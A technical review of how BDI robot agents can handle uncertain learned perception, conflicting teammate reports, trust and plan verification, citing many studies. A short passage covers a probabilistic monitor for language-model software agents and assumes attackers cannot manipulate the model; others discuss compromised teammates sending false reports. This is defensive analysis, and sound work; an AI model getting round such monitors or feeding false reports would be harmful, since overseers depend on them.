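About 95% of confident predictions were right, but only 65% of confident collision warnings were, although each had a score of at least 0.8. Collision courses made up just 11% of the test cases, so the overall figure mostly reflects the network's high accuracy on safe courses. Engineers should check calibration separately for each label, especially the rare label that triggers a safety plan.

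Calibration also applies only to inputs like the ones engineers used to fit it. Softmax divides the whole score among the classes the network was trained on, so if mud covers the lens, the drone's network still outputs "flooded" or "dry", perhaps with a high score. One odd image may mean little, but a run of them suggests that the surroundings or the camera have changed. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) proposes window-based monitoring of perception networks, with redundancy so that repairs do not interrupt prediction.

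The network can also change. Suppose a supplier installs a new version that finds 98% of floods but flags 10% of dry patches. The share of correct alarms falls from 16% to 9%. The agent still receives `flooded(p17)`, and its plans and code have not changed, so tests of the agent alone would not reveal the difference. Engineers can run every new version on a fixed set of labelled images before installing it, and store the version number with each belief so they can later trace a bad decision to the right model.

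### What BDI researchers have built

Andrea Agiollo and Andrea Omicini's October 2025 survey, *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, covers 98 papers. Its tables list 8 of these under sensing and 7 under belief revision, and 50 of the 98 use large language models. Most of the work on belief revision converts sensor output into beliefs without resolving conflicts between those beliefs. Agiollo and Omicini also found no framework for connecting advanced learned perception to popular agent languages such as Jason.

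They suggest that the gap exists because several steps of BDI reasoning need output that a program can check and, if necessary, repair, whereas most learned models are black boxes. For sensing, they also cite the machine-learning community's preference for general-purpose tools and the long separation between the two fields. Language models, by contrast, gave researchers a ready way to write beliefs and plans as text. These explanations are plausible, but the survey does not test them. Its counts measure attention within agent research and exclude the large general literature on learned perception.

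*An ML-BDI Reasoner to Support Crime Investigation in Digital Forensics* (Deconto, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that passes a classifier's confidence to a Jason agent. The system uses a building's sensors to estimate whether a room was occupied, and by how many people. The agent receives the sensor readings, along with a prediction and a confidence score from a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The agent accepts the prediction if confidence is high, and otherwise falls back on written rules or abstains. It logs the plan, time, confidence and sensor state for each decision.

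Deconto and colleagues tested the agent by erasing readings at random and simulating sensor outages. Over ten runs the agent intervened 2,156 times and was right in 1,636 cases (76%) and wrong in 520. The forest made only 1,005 errors in those runs, so it must also have been right in many of the cases where the agent was right. Deconto and colleagues report neither the confidence threshold nor how often the agent abstained, which makes it hard to judge whether it intervened at the right times. A strength of the design is that a programmer can make the agent distrust a confident prediction based on missing data, because the agent knows which sensors have failed.

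### Modelling a network by its mistakes

A confusion matrix counts how often a classifier gives each label for each true class. Engineers can use these frequencies in place of the camera and the network, which are too complex to model directly. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From 11,108 images they obtained these frequencies for the aircraft's heading:

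| True heading | Network reads straight | Network reads left | Network reads right |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They put the frequencies into a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The chain tracks the aircraft's true position and heading. At each step, it draws an estimate from the matching row, applies the controller's rule for that estimate and moves the aircraft.

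Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight. The network classifies the heading as left with probability 30%, and if it classifies the position correctly, the controller turns the aircraft right. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and heading right, where the network classifies the heading correctly only 52% of the time. In this simplified model, a second mistaken right turn takes the aircraft past the permitted 35 degrees. The model checker PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such sequences to get the chance of an error within a given number of steps. The network's overall heading accuracy of 70% is not enough to calculate this chance, because the effect of a mistake depends on where the aircraft is.

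An engineer could analyse a BDI agent in the same way by replacing the controller with the agent's choice of plan. The result would depend on the same assumptions that Păsăreanu and colleagues state, namely that the test images are independent samples of what the camera will see in operation and that the mix of images doesn't change over time. The chain also draws a fresh error at every step, but on a real taxiway, a shadow that misleads the network in one frame will probably still be there in the next.

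*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes the assumption of a fixed mix of environmental conditions by building a separate model of perception for each condition, so errors at night are not hidden in an average that includes daytime.

The frequencies are estimates, and *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each one with an interval. Its example is a car that has to detect an obstacle and brake. The distance to the obstacle is divided into bins, and a confidence interval is calculated for the detection rate in each. With ten bins, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.5% to give 95% confidence that all ten contain the true detection rates.

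They then widen the intervals, because the detection rate also varies within a bin. In their synthetic test, the rate is 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres, so a single average over those distances would overestimate detection at the far end. With the widened intervals, the calculated range contained the car's actual probability of staying safe at every bin width they tried, whereas without widening it did so only when the bins were very small.

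Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability of safety lies within the calculated range with the chosen confidence. The proof assumes that they have not underestimated the variation within bins and that the model of the car's movement and braking includes everything the real car can do.

### Sets of labels instead of one label

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Suppose an engineer has 99 labelled calibration images and wants that probability to be 95%. For each image, the engineer subtracts the network's score for the true class from 1, then takes the 95th smallest result, say 0.9. For a new image, the set includes every class with a score of at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Scores of 0.97 for "flooded" and 0.03 for "dry" give the set {flooded}, while 0.7 and 0.3 give {flooded, dry}.

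The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, though the sets will then be large. The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. The output also suits a BDI agent well, because the agent can adopt the label as a belief when the set contains only one, and can leave the belief undecided and trigger a sensing plan when the set contains both.

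However, the 95% is an average over all images, so rare events are a problem here too. If 1% of patches are flooded, a method that always answers {dry} is right 99% of the time but misses every flood. An engineer can avoid this by calibrating on flooded and dry images separately. A 95% guarantee for floods then requires at least 19 flooded images, and preferably many more.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a simulated version of the taxiing task. The system allows an action only if it is acceptable for every state in the predicted set. A higher guarantee produced larger sets, which reduced failures but more often left no acceptable action. With a 95% guarantee, the system could be more likely to complete its run than one that trusted single labels, but with higher guarantees it was less likely to because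 it got stuck so often.

The guarantee also covers only one observation at a time. If each set misses the true state 5% of the time and the misses are independent, the probability that all 30 sets in a 30-step run contain the true state is only 21%. The robot's actions affect which images it sees, so images from random positions are not exchangeable with those it sees in operation. Scarbro and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole run to future work.

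### Verifying the network itself

Tools can prove some properties of a neural network, such as local robustness, which means that no change to an input within a given distance alters the label. This guarantee is exact, but it doesn't show that the label is correct. A network can label a picture of a pond "flooded" and give the same wrong label to every slightly altered version. To prove that the label is correct, a tool would need a formal definition of a flood in terms of pixels, which nobody has.

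Calinescu and colleagues use robustness as a sign that a label is probably right, and use test data to measure the network's accuracy on inputs that pass the robustness check. Păsăreanu and colleagues similarly use a run-time check for patterns of activity inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. About 82% of the images passed, and among those the accuracy for heading rose from 70% to 76%. Both studies use test data to estimate how far to trust a label, so the estimates have the same weaknesses as a confusion matrix.

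### Combining uncertain beliefs without assuming independence

A plan often depends on several uncertain beliefs. Suppose a context condition requires two aisles to be clear, and the agent believes each is clear with probability 0.9. If the beliefs are independent, the condition holds with probability 0.81. Without that assumption, the probability can be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9. The assumption matters more when there are more beliefs. With ten beliefs at 0.9 each, the probability is about 0.35 if they are independent, but could be as low as 0 if they are not.

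*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds of this kind for software agents built on language models. In its example, an agent must not send data outside the company if either of two messages refers to a confidential matter. A classifier estimates the probability of this as 0.45 for one message and 0.25 for the other. A program that compares each probability with a threshold of 0.5 treats both messages as harmless. But the probability that at least one refers to a confidential matter is 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.70 if they are not.

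Calculating the worst case exactly takes a number of variables that grows exponentially with the number of uncertain facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that considers facts only one at a time and in pairs. It can overstate the risk and block a harmless action, but it never understates the risk if the input probabilities are correct bounds. A BDI agent could use the same method to decide whether a context condition is probable enough for a plan to run. This seems the better default for safety conditions, since a single camera or network often supplies several beliefs.

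### Language models as sources of beliefs

A language model can turn an operator's message or a maintenance log into beliefs, which is hard to do with hand-written rules. Some designs use language models much more widely. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which beliefs are ordinary sentences and developers write plans in a restricted form of natural language. A learned model predicts whether the beliefs imply a plan's context condition.

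Such beliefs are easy for people to read but harder for a program to check. In Jason, a program can simply look up whether `hot(c)` is in the belief base, but NatBDI relies on a learned model to judge whether "the meter at C shows a normal reading" implies "C is safe to enter". That judgement can be wrong even if every belief is true. If the belief and the judgement are each right 95% of the time, the probability that both are right could be as low as 90%. Contradictions are also harder to find, because "aisle 2 is blocked" and "the robot can go through aisle 2" share no symbol that a program could compare.

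It is safer to keep the symbolic agent and let the language model only propose beliefs. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* recommends this division, with explicit rules for what the agent adopts and a record of where each item came from. For the inspection robot, the model could choose from a fixed list of statements such as `hot(c)`, and the program would store the original message and its time with each statement. Under a cautious rule, the agent would adopt a warning at once but require a measurement before accepting that C is cool. The fixed list guarantees that a belief has the right form, but the belief could still be false. For example, the model might turn "C was hot until they moved the drum" into `hot(c)`.

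Solko-Breslin and colleagues treat the language model much like any other unreliable sensor. An engineer runs it on labelled examples, counts the failures and calculates an upper confidence bound on its error rate. If there are no failures in 300 independent trials, the bound is just under 1% at 95% confidence. The method does not require access to the model's internals or trust in its stated confidence. In tests on software agents that use terminals and other tools, their monitor balanced security and usefulness better than earlier methods.

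The bound applies only to messages like those in the trials and to the model version the engineer tested. It also holds only if an attacker can't make failures more likely, either because the messages come from trusted sources or because the model resists manipulation. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume this without testing it. A robot that accepts messages from anyone who can reach it would not meet that condition.

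## Combining reports from other agents

A robot that works in a team has to accept messages from its teammates, and any of them can be false. The sender may have misread a sensor, be reporting outdated information, or be repeating what a third agent told it. Someone may also have taken control of the sender or be imitating it over the network. A message is therefore evidence whose weight depends on who observed what, and when.

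Agent languages do not enforce this view. *Automating Belief Revision for AgentSpeak* describes how Jason handled messages in 2006. It added information from trusted senders to the belief base without checking whether it contradicted existing beliefs. If one teammate reported `hot(c)` and another reported `~hot(c)`, where `~` means that the statement is explicitly false, the agent held both beliefs. A plan with the condition `not hot(c)` would not apply, but a plan with the condition `~hot(c)` would, despite the report that `c` was hot. To prevent this, the programmer had to require both conditions.

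### Rules for conflicting reports

The simplest rule replaces the old belief with the most recently received report, which goes wrong when messages arrive late. Suppose a teammate tells a robot at 10:00 that an aisle is blocked and at 10:05 that it is clear, but the radio delays the first message until 10:06. The robot then wrongly believes the aisle is blocked. Comparing the times of the observations fixes this if the senders' clocks agree, but a malicious sender can put any time on a message.

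A more principled approach is AGM revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published the theory in 1985. It restores consistency while changing as few beliefs as possible. The theory describes an ideal reasoner that believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and it sets out requirements, called postulates, for any rational change. Alechina, Jago and Logan, in *Resource-bounded belief revision and contraction*, list six basic postulates for revision and six for removing a belief. Four matter most for messages:

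- Success: after the revision, the agent believes the new statement.
- Consistency: the new set of beliefs contains a contradiction only if the new statement contradicts itself.
- Vacuity: if the new statement doesn't conflict with the old beliefs, the agent simply adds it and draws the consequences.
- Recovery: if the agent removes a statement and then adds it again, it gets back all its old beliefs.

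Success is a poor requirement for messages because it would make the robot accept every report, so a compromised teammate could make it believe almost anything. Vacuity causes a similar problem because it requires the robot to accept any report that doesn't conflict with its beliefs. If the robot knows nothing about waypoint C, it would have to accept a false report that C is cool.

The postulates also leave some choices open. Suppose the robot believes that its radiation meter works and that the meter gave a low reading at C. A fixed rule states that a low reading from a working meter means C is cool. If the robot accepts a teammate's report that C is not cool, it must give up one of its beliefs about the meter, and the principle of least change does not determine which.

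Alechina, Jago and Logan settle such choices by ranking statements in order of preference. The agent adds the new statement, applies its rules and looks for contradictory pairs. From each pair it removes the less preferred statement, along with the least preferred premise of every rule that would derive it again. The version designed for Jason prefers percepts to messages, and newer information to older information of the same kind. The agent can therefore reject a new report, which is an advantage when the report comes from a teammate. Because new reports can be rejected, the method does not satisfy the success postulate, but it satisfies all the other basic revision postulates.

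The method is also fast. Standard revision of a finite set of beliefs in classical logic is NP-complete or harder. With this method, removing a belief takes time proportional to *kr* + *n*, where *n* is the number of beliefs, *r* the number of rules and *k* the largest number of premises in a rule. *Preference-based belief revision for rule-based agents* (2008), a later paper by the same researchers, proves that a full revision takes polynomial time. The method is fast because it uses a weaker logic, in which the agent can't reason by cases. For example, if one rule calls for stopping when a door is open and another calls for stopping when it is closed, an agent with no belief about the door doesn't conclude that it should stop.

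Removing a belief in this way violates the recovery postulate. If a teammate's false report makes the robot give up the belief that C is cool, the robot also loses a belief about its meter. When the teammate corrects itself, the robot regains the belief that C is cool but not the one about the meter. Dragoni and Giorgini (1997), in *Belief revision through the belief-function formalism in a multi-agent environment*, propose a principle that would prevent this lasting loss. They drop the priority of new information and require the agent to readopt any former belief whenever possible.

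Ranking sources by credibility is another way for an agent to decide when to reject a new report. In *Modeling knowledge dynamics in multi-agent systems based on informants* (Tamargo, García and colleagues, 2010), agents store each statement with the name of the agent that supplied it. Each agent ranks the others for itself and can reject a report that contradicts information from a more credible source. If it changes an informant's rank, the credibility of everything that informant reported changes too, without any edit to the belief base.

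The agent can also add weights of evidence, as in a compact epistemic state. Addition gives the same result in any order, so a delayed message has the same effect as a prompt one, but the result depends on how many copies of a message arrive.

### One flood counted twice

Suppose drone A sees a flood and gives the observation a weight of 2. It tells drones B and C, and both tell drone D. D has flown over the same area and holds evidence of weight 3 against a flood. Adding both reports gives D the pair (4, 3), so it believes there is a flood. But both reports come from A's single observation, so the pair should be (2, 3) and D should believe there is no flood. If each unit of weight doubles the odds, D puts the odds of a flood at 2 to 1 when they should be 1 to 2.

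The error can grow without limit. If B and C send each other their total weight for the flood every minute, and each adds what it receives to its own total, both totals double with each exchange. After five exchanges, each drone has a weight of 64, although the only observation justifies 2.

Losing a message also changes the outcome. If the radio drops C's report, D is left with (2, 3) and reaches the right conclusion by accident. A network that resends unacknowledged messages can lead D to the wrong conclusion, because if the acknowledgement of a report is lost, D may receive the report again and count it twice.

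The rules lead D to different conclusions:

| Rule | What D believes | Does order of arrival matter? | Does a repeated report matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| newest report replaces the old belief | flood | yes | if it arrives after a newer report that conflicts with it |
| AGM revision | flood | yes | if it arrives after a newer report that conflicts with it |
| weights add | flood, by 4 to 3 | no | yes |
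| sources ranked, own percepts first | no flood | only between sources of equal rank | no |

Ranking gives the right answer here, but only because D prefers its own sensors. In the method of Alechina, Jago and Logan, a belief is as strong as its best justification, and a justification is as strong as its weakest premise. Because only the best justification counts, repeating a report doesn't strengthen a belief, but neither does confirming it independently. If B and C had each seen the flood, (4, 3) would be correct, and D would still reject their reports. To tell repetition from independent confirmation, D has to know where the reports came from.

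### Labels, discounts and limits

Jason labels each belief with its source, which can be perception, the agent itself or a named sender. A message's label names its sender, so D's belief in the flood would be labelled with B and C but not A. Source labels alone do not stop D from counting A's report twice. Tamargo and colleagues allow the name stored with a statement to be either the agent that passed it on or the agent that produced it, and D needs the name of the agent that produced it.

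Provenance is a fuller record of where information came from. A could give its observation an identifier such as A-17, which B and C would forward unchanged. D then keeps a set of distinct observations, ignoring extra copies of A-17, and adds up their weights. The result is (2, 3) regardless of the order in which reports arrive or the number of copies. Digital signatures would also stop B from inventing observations in A's name, though B could still sign a false observation of its own.

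Reports from agents with different identifiers are not necessarily independent evidence. Two drones with the same classifier can make the same mistake about the same pond. The diagnostic agents that Dowdeswell and colleagues built for a heating system get all their information about the building through the sensors of the system they are diagnosing. If several such agents rely on the same faulty temperature sensor, their agreement is not additional evidence that the reading is correct.

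Provenance also helps an agent undo the effects of a bad report. Alechina, Bordini and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent that concludes a company is good to buy, partly because a trusted agent reported rising sales. One version of their algorithm tracks the reasons for each belief, so if the trader stops trusting that agent, it also withdraws the conclusion. A version closer to AGM keeps the conclusion as long as nothing contradicts it. Tracking reasons is safer for a robot with a compromised teammate. Neither version stops a plan that is already running, so the programmer has to write another plan that drops the intention when the belief disappears.

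An agent can also discount reports according to how much it trusts the sender. If D halves the weight of hearsay, B and C contribute 1 each and the pair is (2, 3). This discount gives the right result only because two drones happened to repeat A's report. If four had repeated it, the pair would be (4, 3) again.

A single trust score per sender can mislead too, because a robot with an accurate scanner may have a broken radiation meter. In *Domain-specific Trust for Context-aware BDI Agents*, Casals, Fermé and Brandão propose a separate rating for each subject, but they have not tested the idea in an experiment. A new teammate has no record to rate. In *Belief Integration and Source Reliability Assessment*, Liberatore writes that researchers usually assume such sources are equally reliable. Liberatore's method instead tries out a possible reliability ranking, merges the reports using that ranking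 and checks the outcome.

A good record is weak protection against a sender that benefits from one well-timed lie. In *A Belief-Based Approach to Measuring Message Acceptability*, da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata make acceptance depend partly on what the agent believes about the sender's goals. Another defence is to limit how much one sender can contribute, and the limit follows from the chance that the sender is compromised. Suppose that with probability *q* an attacker controls a teammate and would send the same reports whether or not there is a flood. If there is no flood, the probability of those reports is at least *q*. If there is a flood, it is at most 1. So:

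P(reports | flood) / P(reports | no flood) ≤ 1/*q*, and the total weight is at most log₂(1/*q*)

With *q* = 1/16, all the teammate's reports about the flood together can contribute at most 4 units, however many it sends and however good its sensors are. This limit protects against a single agent that lies repeatedly, but it would not have helped D, because B and C contributed only 2 units each.

Each remedy has weaknesses when senders collude or messages go missing:

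| Remedy | If senders collude | If messages get lost |
|---|---|---|
| source labels | one false report appears to have several sources | a well-supported belief can appear to have one source |
| observation identifiers | each sender invents its own observation | one surviving copy is enough, but an observation with no surviving copy has no effect |
| discounting by trust | senders vouch for each other | an honest sender with a weak radio can look unreliable |
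| limit per sender | three senders get three times the limit | a false report may meet no opposition |

When robots share a software flaw, one attacker can take control of several at once, so the limit should apply to the whole group. The receiving robot also needs a fixed list of permitted senders, or an attacker could get around the limit by inventing new senders.

### Experiments with unreliable teammates

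*Distributed Knowledge Elicitation through the Dempster-Shafer theory of Evidence* (Dragoni, Giorgini and Bolognini, 1996) describes a simulation in which five agents had to judge each other without any outside check. One file contained true statements and another contained their negations. Each agent read from the true file with a fixed frequency, called its capacity, and exchanged statements with the others at random. When statements conflicted, the agents judged them by the estimated reliability of their sources, and they kept revising those estimates.

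Communication made the less capable agents' beliefs more accurate and the more capable agents' beliefs less accurate, with no change on average. All the agents lost some reputation for reliability. The capable agents lost less than the others when the average capacity was above 0.5, but more when it was below 0.5, because the group then judged the capable minority to be unreliable. Dragoni and colleagues call this the majority effect. They report the direction of these effects but not their size.

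Simple voting has the same threshold. The majority of five independent agents is right 94% of the time if each agent is right 80% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. A colluding majority in a team of robots could therefore destroy the reputation of the honest robots, whose reports would then carry too little weight to correct the error.

An agent can judge other agents' reports better if it sometimes finds out the truth. In *From cognitive trust theories to computational trust*, Hübner, Lorini and colleagues (2009) programmed a Jason agent for a simulated market in which agents appraise paintings and ask each other for opinions. After each round, the simulator reveals the paintings' true values. The agent trusts a partner only if the partner has answered more than 90% of its requests and has an accuracy score above 0.5. The score starts at 0.5, and after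 each round the agent averages it with the accuracy of the partner's latest opinions.

Hübner and colleagues compared four versions of this agent: one with both tests, one with only the accuracy test, one with only the response test, and one that trusted everybody. The other participants were four honest agents, one cheat, and two "lazy" agents, which claimed to be experts but never answered. The version with both tests earned the most on average over ten runs. The version with only the accuracy test kept asking the lazy agents as often as the honest ones, because not answering left their scores unchanged.

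The experiment is good evidence that an agent should judge willingness to help separately from ability. A robot would find reports harder to check than the agent in the experiment did, because it may be able to find out whether an aisle is clear only by driving there. The 90% threshold would also exclude an honest teammate whose radio loses 15% of its replies. A partner with a perfect score keeps the agent's trust until after its first lie. One completely wrong round lowers the score from 1 to 0.5 and ends the trust, but in a waste store one lie may be enough to cause harm.

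### What a model checker can establish

A model checker can examine every order in which messages might arrive, including ones nobody would think to test. It can check consistency, meaning that no agent ever believes both a statement and its negation. It can also check agreement, for example that B and C eventually hold the same belief about the flood and keep it, although that belief may be false. Agreement depends on what the model assumes about the radio, because if every message can get lost, there are runs in which the drones never agree.

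For safety, the most useful check is whether one faulty sender can trigger an unsafe plan. An engineer can model a teammate as able to send any message at any step, without guessing what an attacker would want. Suppose the inspection robot has measured C and holds `hot(c)` at (7, 0), and each message that C is cool adds 2 to the weight against. The robot must never set off for C while its own measurements show that C is hot. The model checker would find a violation after four false messages, because the pair would then be (7, 8) and a plan that requires ¬hot(c) would apply.

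With a limit of 4 units per sender, one faulty teammate can bring the pair only to (7, 4), so the requirement holds whatever that teammate sends. Two faulty teammates can still bring it to (7, 8). In general, *f* faulty senders with a limit of *c* units each cannot reverse the robot's own evidence of weight *w* if *fc* ≤ *w*. The condition includes equality because a tie leaves the robot with no belief.

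If the robot has never measured C, it starts at (0, 0), and one false message is enough to reassure it. In Jason, a programmer could write the condition as `~hot(c)[source(percept)]`, which only the robot's own perception can satisfy. Teammates could then not reassure the robot, however many colluded, but they could still stop it with false warnings. Stopping unnecessarily is usually the better failure for a ground robot, but it may not be for a drone with a low battery.

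The number of cases limits such checks. If five agents can each believe, disbelieve or have no opinion about ten statements, there are 3⁵⁰ (about 7 × 10²³) possible combinations of beliefs, not counting messages in transit. Preconditions and fixed message formats rule out many of these. Weights also need an upper limit, since an unbounded counter gives the model infinitely many states.

Checking agents separately can reduce the work. *Semantic Fusion* (Zaichyk, 2026) describes a system in which each agent sees only the part of a shared memory that concerns it. Before adding an update, an agent checks it against an ontology, a formal list of the permitted kinds of statement and the relations between them. Zaichyk proves that each agent's run is equivalent to its part of the whole system's run, so an engineer can check safety properties locally and extend them to the whole team.

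In a simulated search-and-rescue mission with 250 agents and more than 11,000 accepted updates, the agents' memories converged even when updates reached them unreliably and some agents failed. The ontology check rejects a report that puts a drum in two aisles at once, if the ontology forbids that. But it accepts a false report that has the right form, so the theorem protects only the coherence of the agents' shared picture, which may still be wrong.

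Model checkers can also calculate how likely an agent is to acquire a particular belief. Archibald and colleagues' tool CAN-verify does this by translating an agent's program into a model for the probabilistic model checker PRISM. The model covers a single agent. To include a teammate, an engineer could treat asking it a question as an action with several possible answers, each with a probability and a weight. If the agent asks twice, the model draws a new answer each time, so a misinformed teammate's repeated mistake would count as two independent reports. To prevent this, the engineer would have to add the teammate's belief to the model.

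### Logics of trust

Hübner and colleagues express trust itself as a formula in their agent, which is based on a theory by Castelfranchi and Falcone. In their simplified form of the theory, one agent trusts another to do an action if it has a goal, believes that the other agent will do the action, and believes that the action will achieve the goal. Each belief has a strength between 0 and 1, and the trust is as strong as the weaker belief.

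These strengths do not behave like probabilities. In the underlying logic, two beliefs with a strength of 0.9 give their combination a strength of at least 0.9, whereas two probabilities of 0.9 guarantee a combined probability of only 0.8, as in the example of the two clear aisles. The strengths can help an agent choose between partners, but an engineer should not read them as the chance that a partner will succeed.

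*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) models agents as players in a game with chance events, where each player has goals and intentions that the others cannot see directly. Its logic, PRTL\*, distinguishes trust in another agent's ability from trust in its willingness. An engineer can use it to state a requirement such as "A will eventually trust B, with probability at least 0.9, to complete the inspection".

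In the main example, Alice has 10 dollars and can invest them with Bob, who can turn their combined money into 40. Bob can then share it equally or keep it all. Alice does not doubt his ability, so her decision depends on how likely she thinks he is to share. If she cares only about her expected money, she should invest when that probability is above 1/2, because she would get 20 dollars if he shares and nothing otherwise.

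Checking PRTL\* formulas is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can answer correctly for every model and every formula. This is because an agent's trust can depend on everything it has observed so far, and the number of possible histories is unlimited even when the game has only a few states. Huang and colleagues identify restricted versions of the logic and the models for which an algorithm exists, and some of these algorithms are efficient.

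Even then, the answer depends on probability distributions that describe what each agent expects the others to want. For a robot team, someone would have to estimate these from past behaviour, and records of honest teammates contain little information about what a compromised one would do.

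## Finding errors in plans and conflicts between them

An agent whose beliefs are all true can still cause harm if one of its plans is wrong, or if it mixes the steps of two sound plans in a bad order.

### Errors in a single plan

The inspection robot's plan library could contain any of these errors:

| Error | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| missing plan | every plan for a low battery needs a free charging dock | when the dock is occupied, the robot runs flat in an aisle |
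| context condition too wide | the plan for entering an aisle checks for drums but not for people | the robot drives in while someone is working there |
| context condition too narrow | the plan for stopping requires `heading(b)` | the robot does not stop for an obstacle on the way to C |
| steps in the wrong order | `drive(c); lower_mast` | the raised sensor mast hits a pipe on the way |
| wrong stated effect | `drive(dock)` adds `at(dock)` but does not delete `at(c)` | the robot can run `measure(c)` at the dock and record a low reading for C |
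| harmful recovery | lifting a leaking drum fails, and the backup plan lifts it again from the other side | the drum spills more of its contents |

An action's stated effect can be wrong even if the programmer correctly described what the action normally does. In the standard definition of CAN, the agent updates its beliefs as soon as it executes an action, as though the action always worked. *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, by Archibald, Calder and colleagues, replaces this rule with one in which the action changes a model of the environment. The agent learns the result only when it next perceives that environment, and something else may have undone the action by then.

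Recovering from a failed plan needs particular care because a robot cannot undo what it has already done. Most BDI platforms respond to a failed plan by trying another applicable plan. Jason instead raises a failure event, which the programmer writes a plan to handle. Either way, the second plan starts in a world the first has changed, perhaps with a drum half lifted. If a platform just raised the original event again without recording which plans had failed, it could keep choosing the same failing plan forever.

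CAN's goals can loop in a similar way. The programmer gives each goal a success condition and a failure condition, and the agent keeps trying until one of them holds. If the failure condition is `false`, the agent keeps trying forever unless the success condition becomes true.

A plan can succeed and still be wrong. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, give the example of a traffic controller that turns every signal at a junction green. Each action works, so the agent records a success. Conversely, a plan to route cars across a bridge should fail if an accident has blocked the bridge. Tests therefore need a statement of what the agent should do that is separate from the agent's own record of success.

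### Conflicts between correct plans

Two correct plans can fail together because they need more of a resource than the robot has. Suppose surveying either half of the store uses 60% of a full battery. Each survey plan works alone, but no ordering of their steps completes both without a recharge. Deciding whether a workable schedule exists can be hard. Winikoff and Cranefield cite a proof by Shaw, Farwer and Bordini that the problem is NP-complete for a tree of goals and plans with resource requirements.

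In other cases one plan undoes a condition that the other needs. In *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents*, Yao and Logan describe a Mars rover that is next to a rock and has an image in its data buffer. The first plan collects a sample of the rock and then analyses it, which overwrites the buffer. The second compresses the image and then transmits it, which requires the rover to turn away from the rock. If the rover finishes the first plan before starting the second, it loses the image, and if it finishes the second before starting the first, it is no longer in position to collect the sample. The other four ways of ordering the steps all work, because each begins with collecting the sample and compressing the image.

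Plans can also deadlock, with each waiting for something the other holds. Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, in *CAN-verify*, give a drone two concurrent tasks after a volcanic eruption:

- The dust plan collects dust, which takes up the fast memory (RAM), then analyses it and sends back the result. Sending needs free storage, and afterwards both RAM and storage are free.
- The photo plan focuses the camera, saves the shots, which takes up the storage, and then compresses them. Compressing needs free RAM, and afterwards both are free.

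Both plans have a context condition requiring free RAM and free storage, but this doesn't prevent a conflict, because the agent can adopt both plans before either has used any. If it then collects dust and saves the photographs, the dust plan waits for storage and the photo plan waits for RAM. The six steps have 20 possible orders, and only five satisfy every precondition. In four of these, the drone sends the dust results before it saves any photographs, and in the fifth, it finishes the photo plan before it collects any dust.

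A person can check 20 orders by hand, but not the 184,756 orders in which the steps of two ten-step intentions can be interleaved. Three five-step intentions can be interleaved in 15!/(5!)³ = 756,756 orders.

### Static checks and unit tests

Static analysis examines a program without running it, so it takes the least effort of the checks and is sensible to do first. CAN-verify reports syntax errors, type errors such as a plan used where the program needs a belief, undefined actions, and events with no plan. It can also warn the programmer if an event has fewer or more plans than a chosen limit.

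These checks would find a low-battery event with no plan, but not one whose only plan needs a free dock, because a plan exists. Coverage, which Yao and Logan define as the percentage of world states in which some plan is applicable, can reveal this gap. Suppose the robot has one low-battery plan for when the dock is free and another for when the dock is occupied but the spare battery is charged. These two yes-or-no facts give four states, and the plans cover three. The robot gets stranded in the fourth, where the dock is occupied and the spare battery is not charged.

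Plans with full coverage could still be wrong, since a plan with the condition `true` covers everything. Static analysis also found nothing wrong with the drone's dust and photo plans.

A unit test runs one plan from a chosen set of beliefs and compares the result with what the tester expected. It can reveal that the robot drives before lowering its mast, or that the stop plan does not apply on the way to C, provided the tester thinks of that case. However, tests often replace the motors with a stand-in that applies each action's stated effects, so they can't show when the real motors fail to produce those effects.

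Winikoff and Cranefield point out another difficulty, which is that a goal may behave differently when it comes first than when it follows a failed plan that has already carried out several actions. It is hard to be sure that tests of a subgoal cover all the situations in which the agent might attempt it, so good results for individual subgoals are only weak evidence that the whole agent will behave correctly.

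### Counting the paths through a BDI program

Winikoff and Cranefield calculated how many tests are needed to cover every path through a whole agent program. They represented the program as a goal-plan tree, in which a goal is achieved when one of the plans below it succeeds, and a plan succeeds when all the subgoals below it are achieved.

Their smallest example has three layers of goals, two plans for each goal, and two subgoals for each plan above the bottom layer. It contains 62 actions, and a run without failures executes 13 of them.

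Recovery from failure accounts for most of the paths. Suppose each of a goal's two plans can succeed in *S* ways and fail in *F* ways. Without recovery, the goal can succeed in 2*S* ways. With recovery, the agent can also fail at one plan and then succeed with the other, which adds 2*FS* ways:

successful paths = 2*S* + 2*FS* = 2*S*(1 + *F*)

A plan in the bottom layer is a single action that either works or doesn't, so *S* = *F* = 1 and its goal has 4 successful paths. A plan in the next layer up contains two such goals, so it can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It can fail in 31 ways, and the goal above it therefore has 2 × 16 × 32 = 1,024 successful paths. One more layer gives trillions:

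| Layers of goals | Successful paths without recovery | Successful paths with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
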